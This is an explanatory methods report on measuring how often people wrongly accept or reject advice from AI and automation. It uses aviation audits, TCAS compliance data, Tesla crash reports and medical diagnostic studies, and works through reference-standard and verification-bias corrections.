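The public version of a crash report often lacks its most useful part, the written account of the crash, where an analyst would look for evidence of what the driver did. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep that account confidential, along with the version of the automation and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that federal filings list three more deadly crashes with Tesla's driver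 assistance engaged, and questions how much the public can learn from the redacted records. A record that driver assistance was engaged does not establish that the software caused the crash or that the driver could have prevented it.

NHTSA describes the crash reports as a primary source of information on potential defects, and it did not design the reporting system to measure human performance. The reports can help identify potential defects without a denominator, since a few similar crashes may be enough to start an investigation.

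### Controllers and advisers

A driver who takes over has to recover from a controller's failure, whereas someone who receives AI advice has to judge whether it is right. The driver can see the road and often sees the mistake as the car drifts towards a barrier. A doctor shown a wrong but plausible diagnosis may get no such sign for days, but usually has more than seven seconds to decide and can ask a colleague.

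The takeover request makes the difference larger because it is a correct alert that the car can't cope. A driver who ignores it adds to r, the error rate under correct advice. A failure without a request is closer to wrongly absent advice, so a driver who misses it adds to a, the error rate under wrong advice. Nearly all of the 520 averages in the 2019 meta-analysis come from experiments with requests, so they mostly concern r. An analyst who applied them to an AI system that can't detect its own errors would wrongly assume that its users get a warning.

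California's test drivers are also unrepresentative of ordinary users because they have much more reason to stay alert. Under the state's rules, they are expected to monitor the road and the system and to be able to take over immediately. They know the system is experimental, and watching it is their job. Their error rates would probably be too low for a car owner who has commuted for a year without an incident, or for a radiologist whose software is nearly always right.

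The time-based method carries over better than the numbers do. In the Halden scenario with the stuck relief valve, an AI adviser could tell crews that the valve was shut. An analyst could measure how long crews took to reject the advice and act, then calculate the share that needed more than the five minutes allowed. The analyst would have to count crews that never rejected the advice as failures. The driving experiments also suggest varying whether the crew has another task to do, whether it has seen the failure before, and whether it gets any warning that the system is performing poorly.

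## What do flight data and cockpit observation record?

Airlines record routine flights, and many also let trained observers sit in the cockpit. The recordings show what the aircraft did, and the observers can often see which mistakes the crew made and whether the crew caught them.

### Flight data monitoring

In flight data monitoring, an airline collects its aircraft's recordings of altitude, speed, control positions and autopilot settings. Software scans them for exceedances, moments when a value passes a limit the airline has set. One example is the unstable approach, in which an aircraft near the runway is too fast, too high or not yet configured for landing. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon such an approach and go around.

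Suppose an airline records 100,000 approaches, of which 3,000 are still unstable at the height where its rules require a go-around. If crews go around in 90 of the 3,000, they break the rule in 97% of unstable approaches. That rate is based on a large number of cases and describes professionals at work. But the recording can't show whether a crew failed to notice the problem or noticed it and judged that they could land safely.

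Flight data can also miss an error completely. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to descend to 6,000 feet and a pilot sets the autopilot to 5,000. The autopilot levels off smoothly at 5,000 feet and no value passes a limit. The controller gave the clearance by radio, so the software has no record of it to compare with the setting.

### Line operations safety audits

An observer in the cockpit could have heard the clearance. In a line operations safety audit (LOSA), trained observers ride on normal flights and code what they see. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces the method to work it funded at the University of Texas from 1991, after Delta Air Lines asked whether its course in crew teamwork changed how crews flew. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) explain the premise that crews make errors and meet threats such as bad weather every day, and that what matters is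 how they manage them. Observers therefore record the errors crews catch as well as those they miss.

*Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* describes strict "no-jeopardy" conditions, under which nobody holds crews accountable for the errors observers record. In its own audits, the US Air Force Safety Center also rules out debriefings and interviews about what happened. This protects crews but prevents observers from asking why a pilot accepted a setting.

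The wrong altitude shows how the coding works:

1. The observer notes any threat, such as a late change of runway that kept the crew busy.
2. Setting 5,000 feet is an automation error. If the other pilot skipped the required check of the setting, that is a separate procedural error.
3. The observer records whether anyone detected the wrong setting and acted on it. Here nobody did.
4. The observer codes the outcome. An error can be inconsequential, lead to another error, or put the aircraft in an "undesired aircraft state". Descending below 6,000 feet is an undesired state.
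5. The observer records how the crew dealt with that state, for example by climbing back when the controller queried their altitude.

If the controller had happened to clear the aircraft down to 5,000 feet in time, the error would have been inconsequential even though nobody caught it. An analyst measuring how well crews check their settings should therefore use the response code in step 3, not the outcome in step 4.

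### How often do crews catch automation errors?

The main published figures come from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers that studied how crews use systems such as autopilots and flight management computers. In the audit database, crews detected and acted on 52% of automation errors before these led to a further error or an undesired state. The other 48% include errors that crews noticed too late or noticed and left alone, so fewer than 48% went entirely unnoticed.

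The group also found that 63% of automation errors were inconsequential. If that includes all the errors caught in time, about 11% of all automation errors went uncaught but did no harm. Counting only the 37% with consequences as missed would overstate how well the crews checked.

The 52% is close to the share of information-gathering errors that Korean crews recovered in digital training simulators. But the audit figure probably overstates the share of errors that crews catch, because errors that are hard for crews to see are also hard for observers to see. Suppose observers record 100 errors, crews miss 48 of them, and both miss another 20. Crews would then have missed 68 of 120 errors, or 57%, rather than 48%.

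These figures are shares of recorded errors, so they don't give the chance of an automation error on a given flight. Calculating that requires the number of errors and the number of flights observed. Audits collect both, and some publish rates per flight for other events. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that IranAir's first audit found an average of 2.19 threats per flight, with at least one threat on 73% of flights. IranAir observed at least ten flights in each of its fleets, which is enough to describe common threats but not rare errors.

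The working group also examined a sample of more than 2,200 flights. Observers rated the crew's management of automation as poor or marginal on about 3% of flights before take-off, 10% during take-off and climb, and 12% during descent and landing. These ratings would be an unreliable numerator for an error rate because they often don't match the recorded errors. In the wider database, 22% of flights with no recorded automation error received a poor or marginal rating for automation management, and 57% of flights with a recorded automation error did not receive such a rating.

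The observers' written accounts give a better idea of which errors matter. Among poorly rated crews in take-off and climb, problems with programming the flight computer were about as common as problems with selecting modes, but the mode problems were associated with an adverse consequence twice as often (21% of cases against 10%). In descent, changes from air traffic control were involved in only 16% of the poorly rated cases, but about nine in ten of those had adverse consequences. When the controller changes the plan, the crew has to notice that a previously correct setting is now wrong.

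### Incident reports and accidents

The group compared the audits with accident investigations and with voluntary safety reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It concluded that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. Incident reports are good evidence that this happens, but they can't show how often. They include only events that somebody noticed and chose to report, and no one counts the similar occasions that went well.

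Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) notes that reports of collision-avoidance instructions have been more frequent since 2022. The increase could reflect more encounters, more diligent reporting or both.

The working group found that different problems occurred alongside manual flying errors in accidents, major incidents and voluntary reports. In accidents, for example, these errors often occurred with difficulty in taking over from the automation, while in voluntary reports they occurred with bad weather and trouble managing tasks. An analyst who scaled up from incident reports to estimate accident risk could therefore model the wrong failures.

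Experts need a lot of time to read thousands of narratives, so researchers now use language models to speed up the work. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) trains a model to sort US accident reports into a standard scheme of human errors, and *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) generates possible hazards from ASRS reports. In ASME's *Lessons from the Past*, the NASA contractor Lukman Irshad describes a method that groups aviation and railway reports by theme and retrieves the relevant passages. An expert then uses these passages to record the errors and their causes. Only three errors appeared in both industries, including failure to follow an operating procedure.

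Reading reports faster gives a larger and more consistent count of errors, but still not the number of decisions needed to calculate a rate. The categories can also be too coarse. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) notes that classifying a report does not necessarily recover the individual events in it or how they were connected. A label such as "decision error" could cover both a pilot who followed a wrong recommendation and one who rejected a right one. The first counts towards a and the second towards r. A model that sorts reports for this purpose therefore has to extract what the system advised, whether the advice was right and what the pilot then did.

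### Setting a machine and judging its advice

Most of the automation errors in audits are mistakes pilots make in operating the automation. They enter a wrong number or pick a mode that does something unexpected, and the autopilot carries out the instruction. Someone who judges AI advice has a different task, because the system proposes the action and may itself be wrong. To catch a wrong setting, a pilot usually compares it with a clearance or a chart, but there may be no such reference for checking an AI recommendation.

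Figures for both kinds of error are available for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and, if it predicts a collision, tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. TCAS also has a mode that shows traffic but gives no such instructions, which crews should use only in special circumstances. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, found this mode in use on 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6%) in two weeks of radar data, counting only periods of at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet.

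They believe that most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The mistake is easy to overlook because the display still shows the surrounding traffic. Some cases were probably equipment faults, especially where the same aircraft appeared on several days. If we count only the 291 aircraft that appeared on a single day as crew errors, with one flight each, the rate falls to 0.24%. A reasonable estimate of the HEP for this lasting mode error is about 0.002 to 0.006 per flight. Few aviation sources allow such a direct calculation.

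The same study measured how pilots responded to TCAS instructions, called resolution advisories, across one year and more than nine million flight hours. Pilots must follow an advisory at once, even if it contradicts air traffic control. Michalski and Drozdowski scored each response by what the aircraft was doing eight seconds after the advisory. Under the industry's standard method, 38% of responses were correct and 34% were opposite to the instruction. Under a second method, which allows for reaction time and the limits on normal acceleration, 55% were correct and 1% were opposite. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off, a pilot who takes the expected five seconds to react and then slows the climb at the expected rate will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute after eight seconds. The standard method can score that response as opposite,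 although the pilot did what the designers assumed.

If the advisories are treated as correct advice, these figures are estimates of r. Depending on the method, r is 62% or 45% if every response except a correct one counts as an error, and 34% or 1% if only opposite responses count. The definition of an error affects r more here than any plausible sampling error would. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites an older study in which 23% of pilots manoeuvred the opposite way, and an analyst should find out how that study scored slow responses before using the figure.

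Even by the lenient method, many responses were weak or absent, and the radar data don't show why. About two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, typically issued as the aircraft approached a height where it was due to level off anyway. Pilots who knew this may have seen no reason to hurry. Some may have seen the other aircraft and thought it was safely clear, but pilots' representatives quoted by FlightGlobal warn that the aircraft in view may not be the one on the display.

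The TCAS data give no information about a, because the study did not identify wrong advisories or occasions when TCAS should have given one but did not. They do show why mode errors are a poor substitute for errors of judgement. Airline crews left the system in the wrong mode on well under 1% of flights, but pilots failed to respond fully and correctly to about half of its advisories. The first rate is per flight and the second is per advisory, so they can't be compared as a ratio, but using the first in place of the second would still give a badly wrong estimate.

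| Source | Numerator | Denominator | Main gap for AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data monitoring | Exceedances | Recorded flights or approaches | What the crew saw and intended |
| Safety audits | Errors that an observer coded | Observed flights or coded errors | Errors that the observer missed |
| Voluntary incident reports | Events that someone noticed and reported | None | Unnoticed errors and successful checks |
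| Accident investigations | Accidents involving an error | Flights, from traffic statistics | Errors that caused no accident |
| Radar records of TCAS advisories | Advisories not followed correctly | Advisories assessed | Wrong or missing advisories |

### Observers, confidentiality and access

Crews may check more carefully while someone is watching, like prescribers observed on hospital wards. The no-jeopardy rule gives them less reason to change their behavior for the observer, but can't remove the effect. If it persists, audits underestimate error rates.

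The observers come from the airline under audit, and the working group expected those from different airlines to judge crews by different standards. It was concerned that some observers gave outstanding ratings to crews who had merely followed procedures, which suggests that skipped checks had become normal. Observers who consider skipped checks normal may not code them as errors.

Confidentiality makes honest data possible but limits how analysts can use them. The written accounts in the group's sample were de-identified, so no one could follow a flight from one phase to the next. This meant that no one could link a wrong entry before take-off to a deviation during descent, although some automation errors are dangerous because of that delay.

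*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* explains that EUROCONTROL used ground radar because data from the aircraft are not generally available to outsiders, for logistical, commercial and legal reasons. Airlines can learn more from their own data. In 2025 their trade association, IATA, planned to add compliance measures based on the more lenient method to a dashboard for airlines that share flight data.

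Despite these limits, the data have an advantage that almost no experiment can match, because they come from qualified crews doing routine work, with real passengers and the habits they have formed over years of using reliable automation. TCAS advisories are also as rare as a serious AI failure might be, at about one per 7,000 flight hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one roughly every ten years.

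An airline that introduced an AI adviser could measure a by storing the advice with the flight data and having experts review a sample, much as hospitals do with alerts. Audit observers could note what the recordings don't show, such as whether the crew checked the advice before acting on it.

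## How is it decided that a decision was wrong?

Experimenters who plant errors in the advice know which answers are wrong. Everyone else needs a reference standard, a procedure such as biopsy, follow-up or an expert panel whose result they treat as the truth. They use it to judge both the person's decision and the AI's advice. If the reference standard is mistaken, wrong advice can be counted as correct, which changes both a and r.

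### Tests, later outcomes, panels and procedures

A test result is usually the most trustworthy standard, but doctors order invasive tests only for some patients. In the thyroid studies reviewed in *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, tissue results generally existed only for nodules that surgeons had removed. The studies left out the nodules that doctors were watching, which were probably more often benign.

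Many studies check a decision against another reading of the same image instead of a separate test. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* covers 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, and 33 of them took a person's reading of the same image as the truth. Such readings can be badly wrong. When researchers checked readings of human jaws against tissue analysis, readers had found 16% of the lesions on single X-ray films and 89% on three-dimensional scans. A panel reading single films would call most of the diseased teeth healthy, and a dentist who made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

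A decision can be judged by a later outcome, such as a cancer that appears a year after a clear scan. Such outcomes are hard to dispute, but they take time to appear, and treatment can change them.

Researchers use expert panels when no single test is good enough to establish whether a patient has a condition. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) describes this as the situation for most conditions. The result depends on who sits on the panel and how they decide. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* mentions the influence of "strong personalities" in consensus meetings. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) reports that experts often disagree with each other more than AI models disagree with the experts' consensus.

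Written procedures are the easiest standard to apply, and nuclear and aviation researchers rely on them heavily. Scoring against them measures compliance, so an operator who follows a procedure that doesn't fit the situation is scored as correct. The error rate also depends on the scoring rule, as it did for pilots' responses to TCAS. Using a procedure as the standard is especially risky if the AI takes its advice from that procedure, because the AI would then be right by definition.

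### One set of decisions, five values of a

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same decisions against two reference standards. Fifty-one high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. For each X-ray, the students answered, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The first standard was the labels from the public repository that supplied the X-rays. The second was the judgment of a panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists, who found 23 of the 50 images too borderline to call healthy or diseased.

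The paper gives over-reliance as a share of all decisions. Dividing by the decisions where the AI was wrong gives a:

| Reference standard | Images scored | AI errors | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 15 | 52% |
| Repository labels, images the panel found clear | 27 | 7 | 44% |
| Panel, clear images only | 27 | 6 | 35% |
| Panel, borderline images counted as healthy | 50 | 15 | 46% |
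| Panel, borderline images counted as diseased | 50 | 20 | 52% |

How borderline images are classified affects the type of error even more than the rate. When they were counted as healthy, 247 of the 354 AI errors that students accepted were false alarms. When they were counted as diseased, all 533 accepted errors were missed disease. An analyst who wanted separate rates for omissions and commissions would therefore find mostly commissions under the first rule and only omissions under the second, from the same answers.

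The panel's labels may not be better than the repository's. Before discussion, its members' agreement on healthy versus diseased had a kappa of only 0.38. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that the conclusions changed depending on which of the two expert standards was used.

Another problem is that the AI had learned from labels in the same repository. When scored against the repository labels, students improved by 7.7 percentage points on the borderline images after seeing the AI's answer, but by only 2.5 points on the clear ones. Some of that improvement may just be students adopting the repository's conventions.

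### Panels that have seen the AI's answer

A panel that sees the AI's output may adopt it as the correct answer, and decisions are then judged partly against the AI's own output. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a trial protocol, calls this incorporation bias and warns that it makes the test under study look too accurate. The protocol also notes that withholding the test's results can leave the panel without information it needs for a correct diagnosis.

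*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect with crowd workers who labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions. The study took the majority view of five workers as the truth and scored GPT-4's labels against it with F1, which penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 when the workers had not seen GPT-4's suggestions and 0.79 when they had.

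*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that an AI's estimates also influenced participants in a pathology experiment, though experts judging scans may still resist suggestions better than crowd workers on a subjective task. Even when the AI was further from the truth than the participant's first estimate, its figure had a weight of 0.30 in the final estimate, against 0.64 for the participant's own. In that model, someone who first estimated 40 and then saw 70 would end up at about 49.

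This can make a look dangerously low. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and clinicians accept its answer in 40 of them, so a is 40%. They also err in 18 of the other 900 cases, so r is 2%. A panel that has seen the AI's output wrongly endorses 25 of the 100 wrong answers, 15 that clinicians had accepted and 10 that they had rejected. The records now show 75 cases of wrong advice with 25 errors, so a falls to 33%. The 10 correct rejections are now counted as errors, so r rises to 28/925, or 3%. Clinicians appear to accept wrong advice in 2.5% of all cases, when the true figure is 4%.

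### How label noise limits a small HEP

Suppose people err in 1% of yes-or-no decisions and 3% of the reference labels are wrong at random. In 10,000 decisions there are 100 real errors, and wrong labels hide 3 of them. Wrong labels also make 297 of the 9,900 correct decisions look like errors. The measured rate is therefore 394/10,000, or 3.9%, and three-quarters of the recorded errors never happened. If e is the true error rate and q is the share of wrong labels, then

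measured rate = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q

An analyst who knows q can solve this for e:

e = (measured rate − q)/(1 − 2q)

But q has to be known very precisely. With a measured rate of 3.94%, the true rate is 1.5% if q is 2.5%, 1% if q is 3%, and 0.5% if q is 3.5%. Collecting more decisions would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the labels. If q is 3%, people with a true error rate of 0.1% would have a measured rate of 3.1%, so labels of this quality can't be used to check an HEP of 0.001 from a published table.

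When researchers already know which advice was wrong, this problem has little effect on a large rate such as a. A true rate of 40%, for example, would be measured as 40.6%. In operating records, however, even a large rate can be distorted, because the labels also determine which advice counts as wrong.

If an AI gives wrong advice in 100 of 10,000 cases and 3% of the labels are wrong, the records show 394 cases of wrong advice, of which only 97 are real. If people accept 40% of wrong advice (a) and reject 2% of right advice (r), they erred in about 39 of those 97 cases. In the other 297, the AI was right and people agreed with it about 291 times, but the records list each agreement as an error. The measured a is therefore 330/394, or 84%, instead of 40%. The ratio of false cases to real ones rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

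Random errors in the reference standard make the measured human error rate too high, which is the cautious direction. Shared errors make it too low, because a case that the AI, the clinician and the reference standard all get wrong is counted as correct advice followed by a correct decision.

Real label errors also tend to cluster in difficult cases. If qualified experts split evenly on a case, the majority label is close to random, and nobody can match it reliably. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that where labels are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone answering at random. An HEP from such cases would reflect the ambiguity of the cases more than the person's skill.

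### Reviewing only the disagreements

Verification bias arises when the chance of checking a case depends on what the person or the AI decided. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,100 yes-or-no decisions. Clinicians agreed with the AI in 1,000 and disagreed in 100. Reviewers check all 100 disagreements and find 30 human errors, but they check only 50 of the agreements and find 2.

Counting only the reviewed cases gives an error rate of 32/150, or 21%, which is too high because the reviewers concentrated on disagreements. Treating every agreement as correct gives 30/1,100, or 2.7%, and including the two errors that reviewers found among the agreements raises this to 2.9%. It is better to weight the cases, as with a sample of alerts. Reviewers checked one agreement in 20, so those two errors stand for 40, and the estimate is (30 + 40)/1,100, or 6.4%.

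The correction matters much more for a. The AI was wrong in the 70 disagreements where the clinician was right and in the estimated 40 agreements where both were wrong. That makes about 110 AI errors, so a is 40/110, or 36%. Without the weighting, a would be 2/72, or 3%, and the hospital would conclude that its clinicians catch nearly all of the AI's errors.

Two cases are very little evidence for that 36%:

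| Errors found in 50 agreements | Estimated overall error rate | Estimated a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 22% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 46% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 53% |

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same fragility in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because the test missed no cases among the women who had the definitive examination. A single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%. In their simulations of a screening study with 5,000 people, of whom 10% had the definitive examination, the corrected result was about as precise as that of a study in which all 100 people had it.

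Begg and Greenes devised the best-known correction of this kind. It assumes that cases with the same observed results are equally likely to be checked, whatever the truth is. In the hospital example, the 50 reviewed agreements must resemble the other 950.

The assumption fails if someone picked those 50 because they looked odd. If the true error rate in the other 950 were 1%, the hospital would have about 41 or 42 errors in all, a rate of 3.8%, and the corrected figure of 6.4% would be too high. The corrected figure could also be too low, for example if patients who did badly went to another hospital and their records went with them. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) proposes newer corrections, but these also assume that results are missing at random.

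Weighting cannot help if reviewers check no agreements. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate-cancer study that came close to this. In the study, 403 men had three screening tests. Of the men who tested negative on all three, 220 had no biopsy and one did. Under the Begg and Greenes method, that one man has to represent the other 220, although he had a biopsy only because software had flagged a lesion on his scan. The paper passes on the advice to verify a random share of negatives.

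Some evaluations of medical AI still review only the cases where the AI and the doctors disagree. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with Welsh pathologists who had reported 848 stomach biopsies without its help. The researchers treated a diagnosis as correct if the AI and the pathologists agreed on it. When they differed, at least two experts who knew the AI's finding decided the diagnosis.

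This procedure caught a cancer that a pathologist had reported as a benign ulcer. But the reported sensitivity of 100% is based on 40 malignancies and cannot account for any cancer that both the AI and the pathologist missed. Two such cancers would lower the AI's sensitivity to 95% and raise the pathologists' miss rate from 1 in 40 to 3 in 42. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for imperfect standards, says that researchers typically advise against resolving only the disagreements because doing so biases the estimates.

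### Breast screening and the cancers that surface later

Breast screening reveals false alarms sooner than missed cancers. Radiologists recall some women for further tests, which may include a biopsy, so false alarms come to light within weeks. Women with a clear result have no further tests, so a missed cancer is found only if it later causes symptoms or shows up at the next screening. Doctors call a cancer that emerges between screenings an interval cancer.

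Researchers have to look for these cancers in registries, but many don't. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven linked the records of women with negative results to a regional or national cancer registry.

The MASAI trial followed the women up after screening. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, which compared detected cancers (6.1 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without) and false positives (1.5% in both groups) but could not yet compare missed cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial showed, as it was designed to,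 that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it did not establish that AI lowered the rate.

The sensitivity figures look more impressive because they count only known cancers, and give the share that screening found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, across the whole trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity was therefore 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, with AI and about 74% without.

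But random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, and the known totals are 7.95 per 1,000 with AI and 6.76 without. Apart from chance, the difference is cancers that stayed hidden in the group without AI. Some of these would have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers were mostly small, invasive and confined to the breast, which suggests a real benefit. Even so, the 26% miss rate without AI probably understates the share of all cancers missed, because it doesn't count the hidden ones.

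An interval cancer isn't always a reader's error. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* lists other causes alongside mistakes in seeing or interpreting, such as dense tissue that hides a tumour and tumours that develop with few early signs. Reviewers who look at the old mammogram again will find the cancer easier to see if they know that it followed, so they should read the mammogram mixed with others from women who stayed healthy.

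To get a and r from interval cancers, an analyst also needs to know what the AI indicated at screening. In Norwegian data, about 45% of interval cancers had received the AI's highest risk score at screening, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. If radiologists had been using that AI, misses in this 45% would have counted mainly towards r, and misses in the rest towards a. A high score doesn't prove that the AI had marked the right spot, however. MASAI's published totals are not split this way. Its AI also decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, so the trial measures a whole screening process rather than one person's reading.

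Other trials will add data slowly. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports a three-year programme of nearly 700,000 women. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its interval cancers in January 2026, so the English figures on missed cancers may not arrive until the 2030s.

### When the decision changes the outcome

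An extra test can show sooner whether a decision was wrong, but it can also change the outcome. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women with clear mammograms whom an AI rated as high risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". The scan benefits these women, but a cancer it finds can no longer become an interval cancer, so counting interval cancers would make the mammogram readers look better even though they had read the images no differently.

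Treatment distorts error rates in the same way. Suppose an AI warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and without treatment 60 of them would. Doctors treat all 60 and 10 of the other 40, so the true a is 10/40, or 25%. Treatment works for 45 of the 60, and the other 15 deteriorate. An analyst who scores the warnings by outcome counts the 85 patients who stayed well as false alarms and finds that doctors acted on 55 of them. The measured a is 65% because the analyst counts the 45 successful treatments as responses to false alarms.

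A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with failing lungs whose chance of survival is predicted to be 9%. Doctors withhold an artificial-lung machine from anyone below 10%, the patient dies, and the death appears to confirm the prediction.

Scoring by outcome would then give a = 0 for predictions that are wrong in this way. Whenever doctors accept one, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct. The only predictions counted as wrong are those that doctors correctly overrode.

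Hospitals that monitor a model's accuracy can also misjudge whether it helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can stay accurate after deployment while harming patients, and that a drop in its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may mean that it is helping.

Analysts can partly avoid this problem by judging the decision against a result that treatment cannot change, such as a blood culture taken before the first antibiotic. If there is no such result, a panel can judge the decision using only the records that existed when the doctor made it. If neither is possible, the hospital has to withhold the AI's advice from some clinicians at random and compare their patients' outcomes with those of clinicians who received it.

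### Choosing a remedy

Anyone estimating a from operating records should start with a random audit of agreements, because these include the cases where the person accepted wrong advice. In the hospital example, if reviewers checked 200 agreements instead of 50, each error found would represent 5 agreements instead of 20. If they found 8 errors, the estimate would still be 6.4%, but its 90% interval would narrow from about 4–12% to about 5–9%. The audit can include more of the cases that look risky, as long as reviewers choose cases at random within each group and the analyst knows the probability of selection.

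Some designs need fewer expert reviews. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* compared an updated model with its predecessor by having experts judge only 307 of 4,302 episodes. It estimated specificity at 87.5%, close to the 88.9% from a separate validation. The method needs other inputs to make up for the missing reviews, and uncertainty in those inputs widened the interval around the estimate. A hospital with a new AI adviser is unlikely to have such inputs.

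An audit depends on its reviewers' judgment, so they should judge each case before seeing the AI's output. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, two senior radiologists set the reference standard without the AI's results and consulted them only afterwards to analyse errors. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, a British audit of software that detects bleeding in the brain, each auditor read the scan first and then looked at the original report and the AI's image. That order helps, especially if auditors have to record an opinion before the second step. The METRIC researchers considered this kind of staged process too laborious for their whole trial, but it is more practical for a sample of a few hundred cases.

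*Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* combined these two remedies in a study of screening children for rheumatic heart disease. Every child who screened positive had a full heart scan, as did a stratified random sample of those who screened negative. At least two members of a blinded panel read each scan using written criteria, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then estimated the missing results statistically. An audit of AI advice could use almost the same design.

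Blinding does not help with disease that is invisible on the image. Long follow-up can reveal it, but the AI may have changed by then. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. In the Norwegian data, version 1.7 gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 93.5% for the newer version 2.1.

The remaining option is to include uncertainty about the truth in the calculation. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) recommends scoring answers against probabilities instead of a majority vote, because a majority vote treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous panel. If a panel puts the chance of disease at 70%, a clinician who answers "healthy" gets 0.7 of an error and one who answers "diseased" gets 0.3. Even a perfect clinician would therefore have a measured error rate above zero, and the analyst should report that minimum next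 to the HEP.

More elaborate models estimate how readers vary without treating any of them as correct. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) applied this approach to five readers who marked cell nuclei on breast-cancer slides, with and without an algorithm's suggestions, and compared their marks with the output of a separate AI. Between the two conditions, 19.6% of the readers' judgments switched between agreeing and disagreeing with that AI. Average agreement stayed at about 55% because 515 switches went one way and 503 the other.

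So unstable labels don't always distort an average. But when Olayinka varied the model's assumptions, estimated agreement ranged from about 41% to 65%, while the difference between the two conditions changed much less. An HEP is an absolute level, like the agreement figure. When labels are disputed, an analyst can therefore defend a comparison, such as how much wrong advice raises the error rate, more easily than the error rate itself.

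## How much data does a rare advice failure require?

Even with a perfect reference standard, most logged decisions can't be used to measure how well people catch wrong advice, because the advice was right. A log contains fewer useful cases when the AI is more accurate.

### No errors so far

The human error probability (HEP) can be above zero even when no errors have been recorded. If the true HEP is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent opportunities is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30.

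To support an HEP below 1 in 1,000, an analyst therefore needs about 3,000 opportunities without an error. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the requirement to about 4,700 opportunities. Operators whose true HEP is below 1 in 1,000 can easily fail this test. If their true HEP is 1 in 2,000, they have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 opportunities without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

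The rule also assumes that the opportunities are independent. Suppose ten operators each supply 300 opportunities, and the correlation between one person's responses is just 0.01. The usual correction reduces the 3,000 opportunities to the equivalent of about 750 independent ones, which raises the bound from 0.001 to 0.004.

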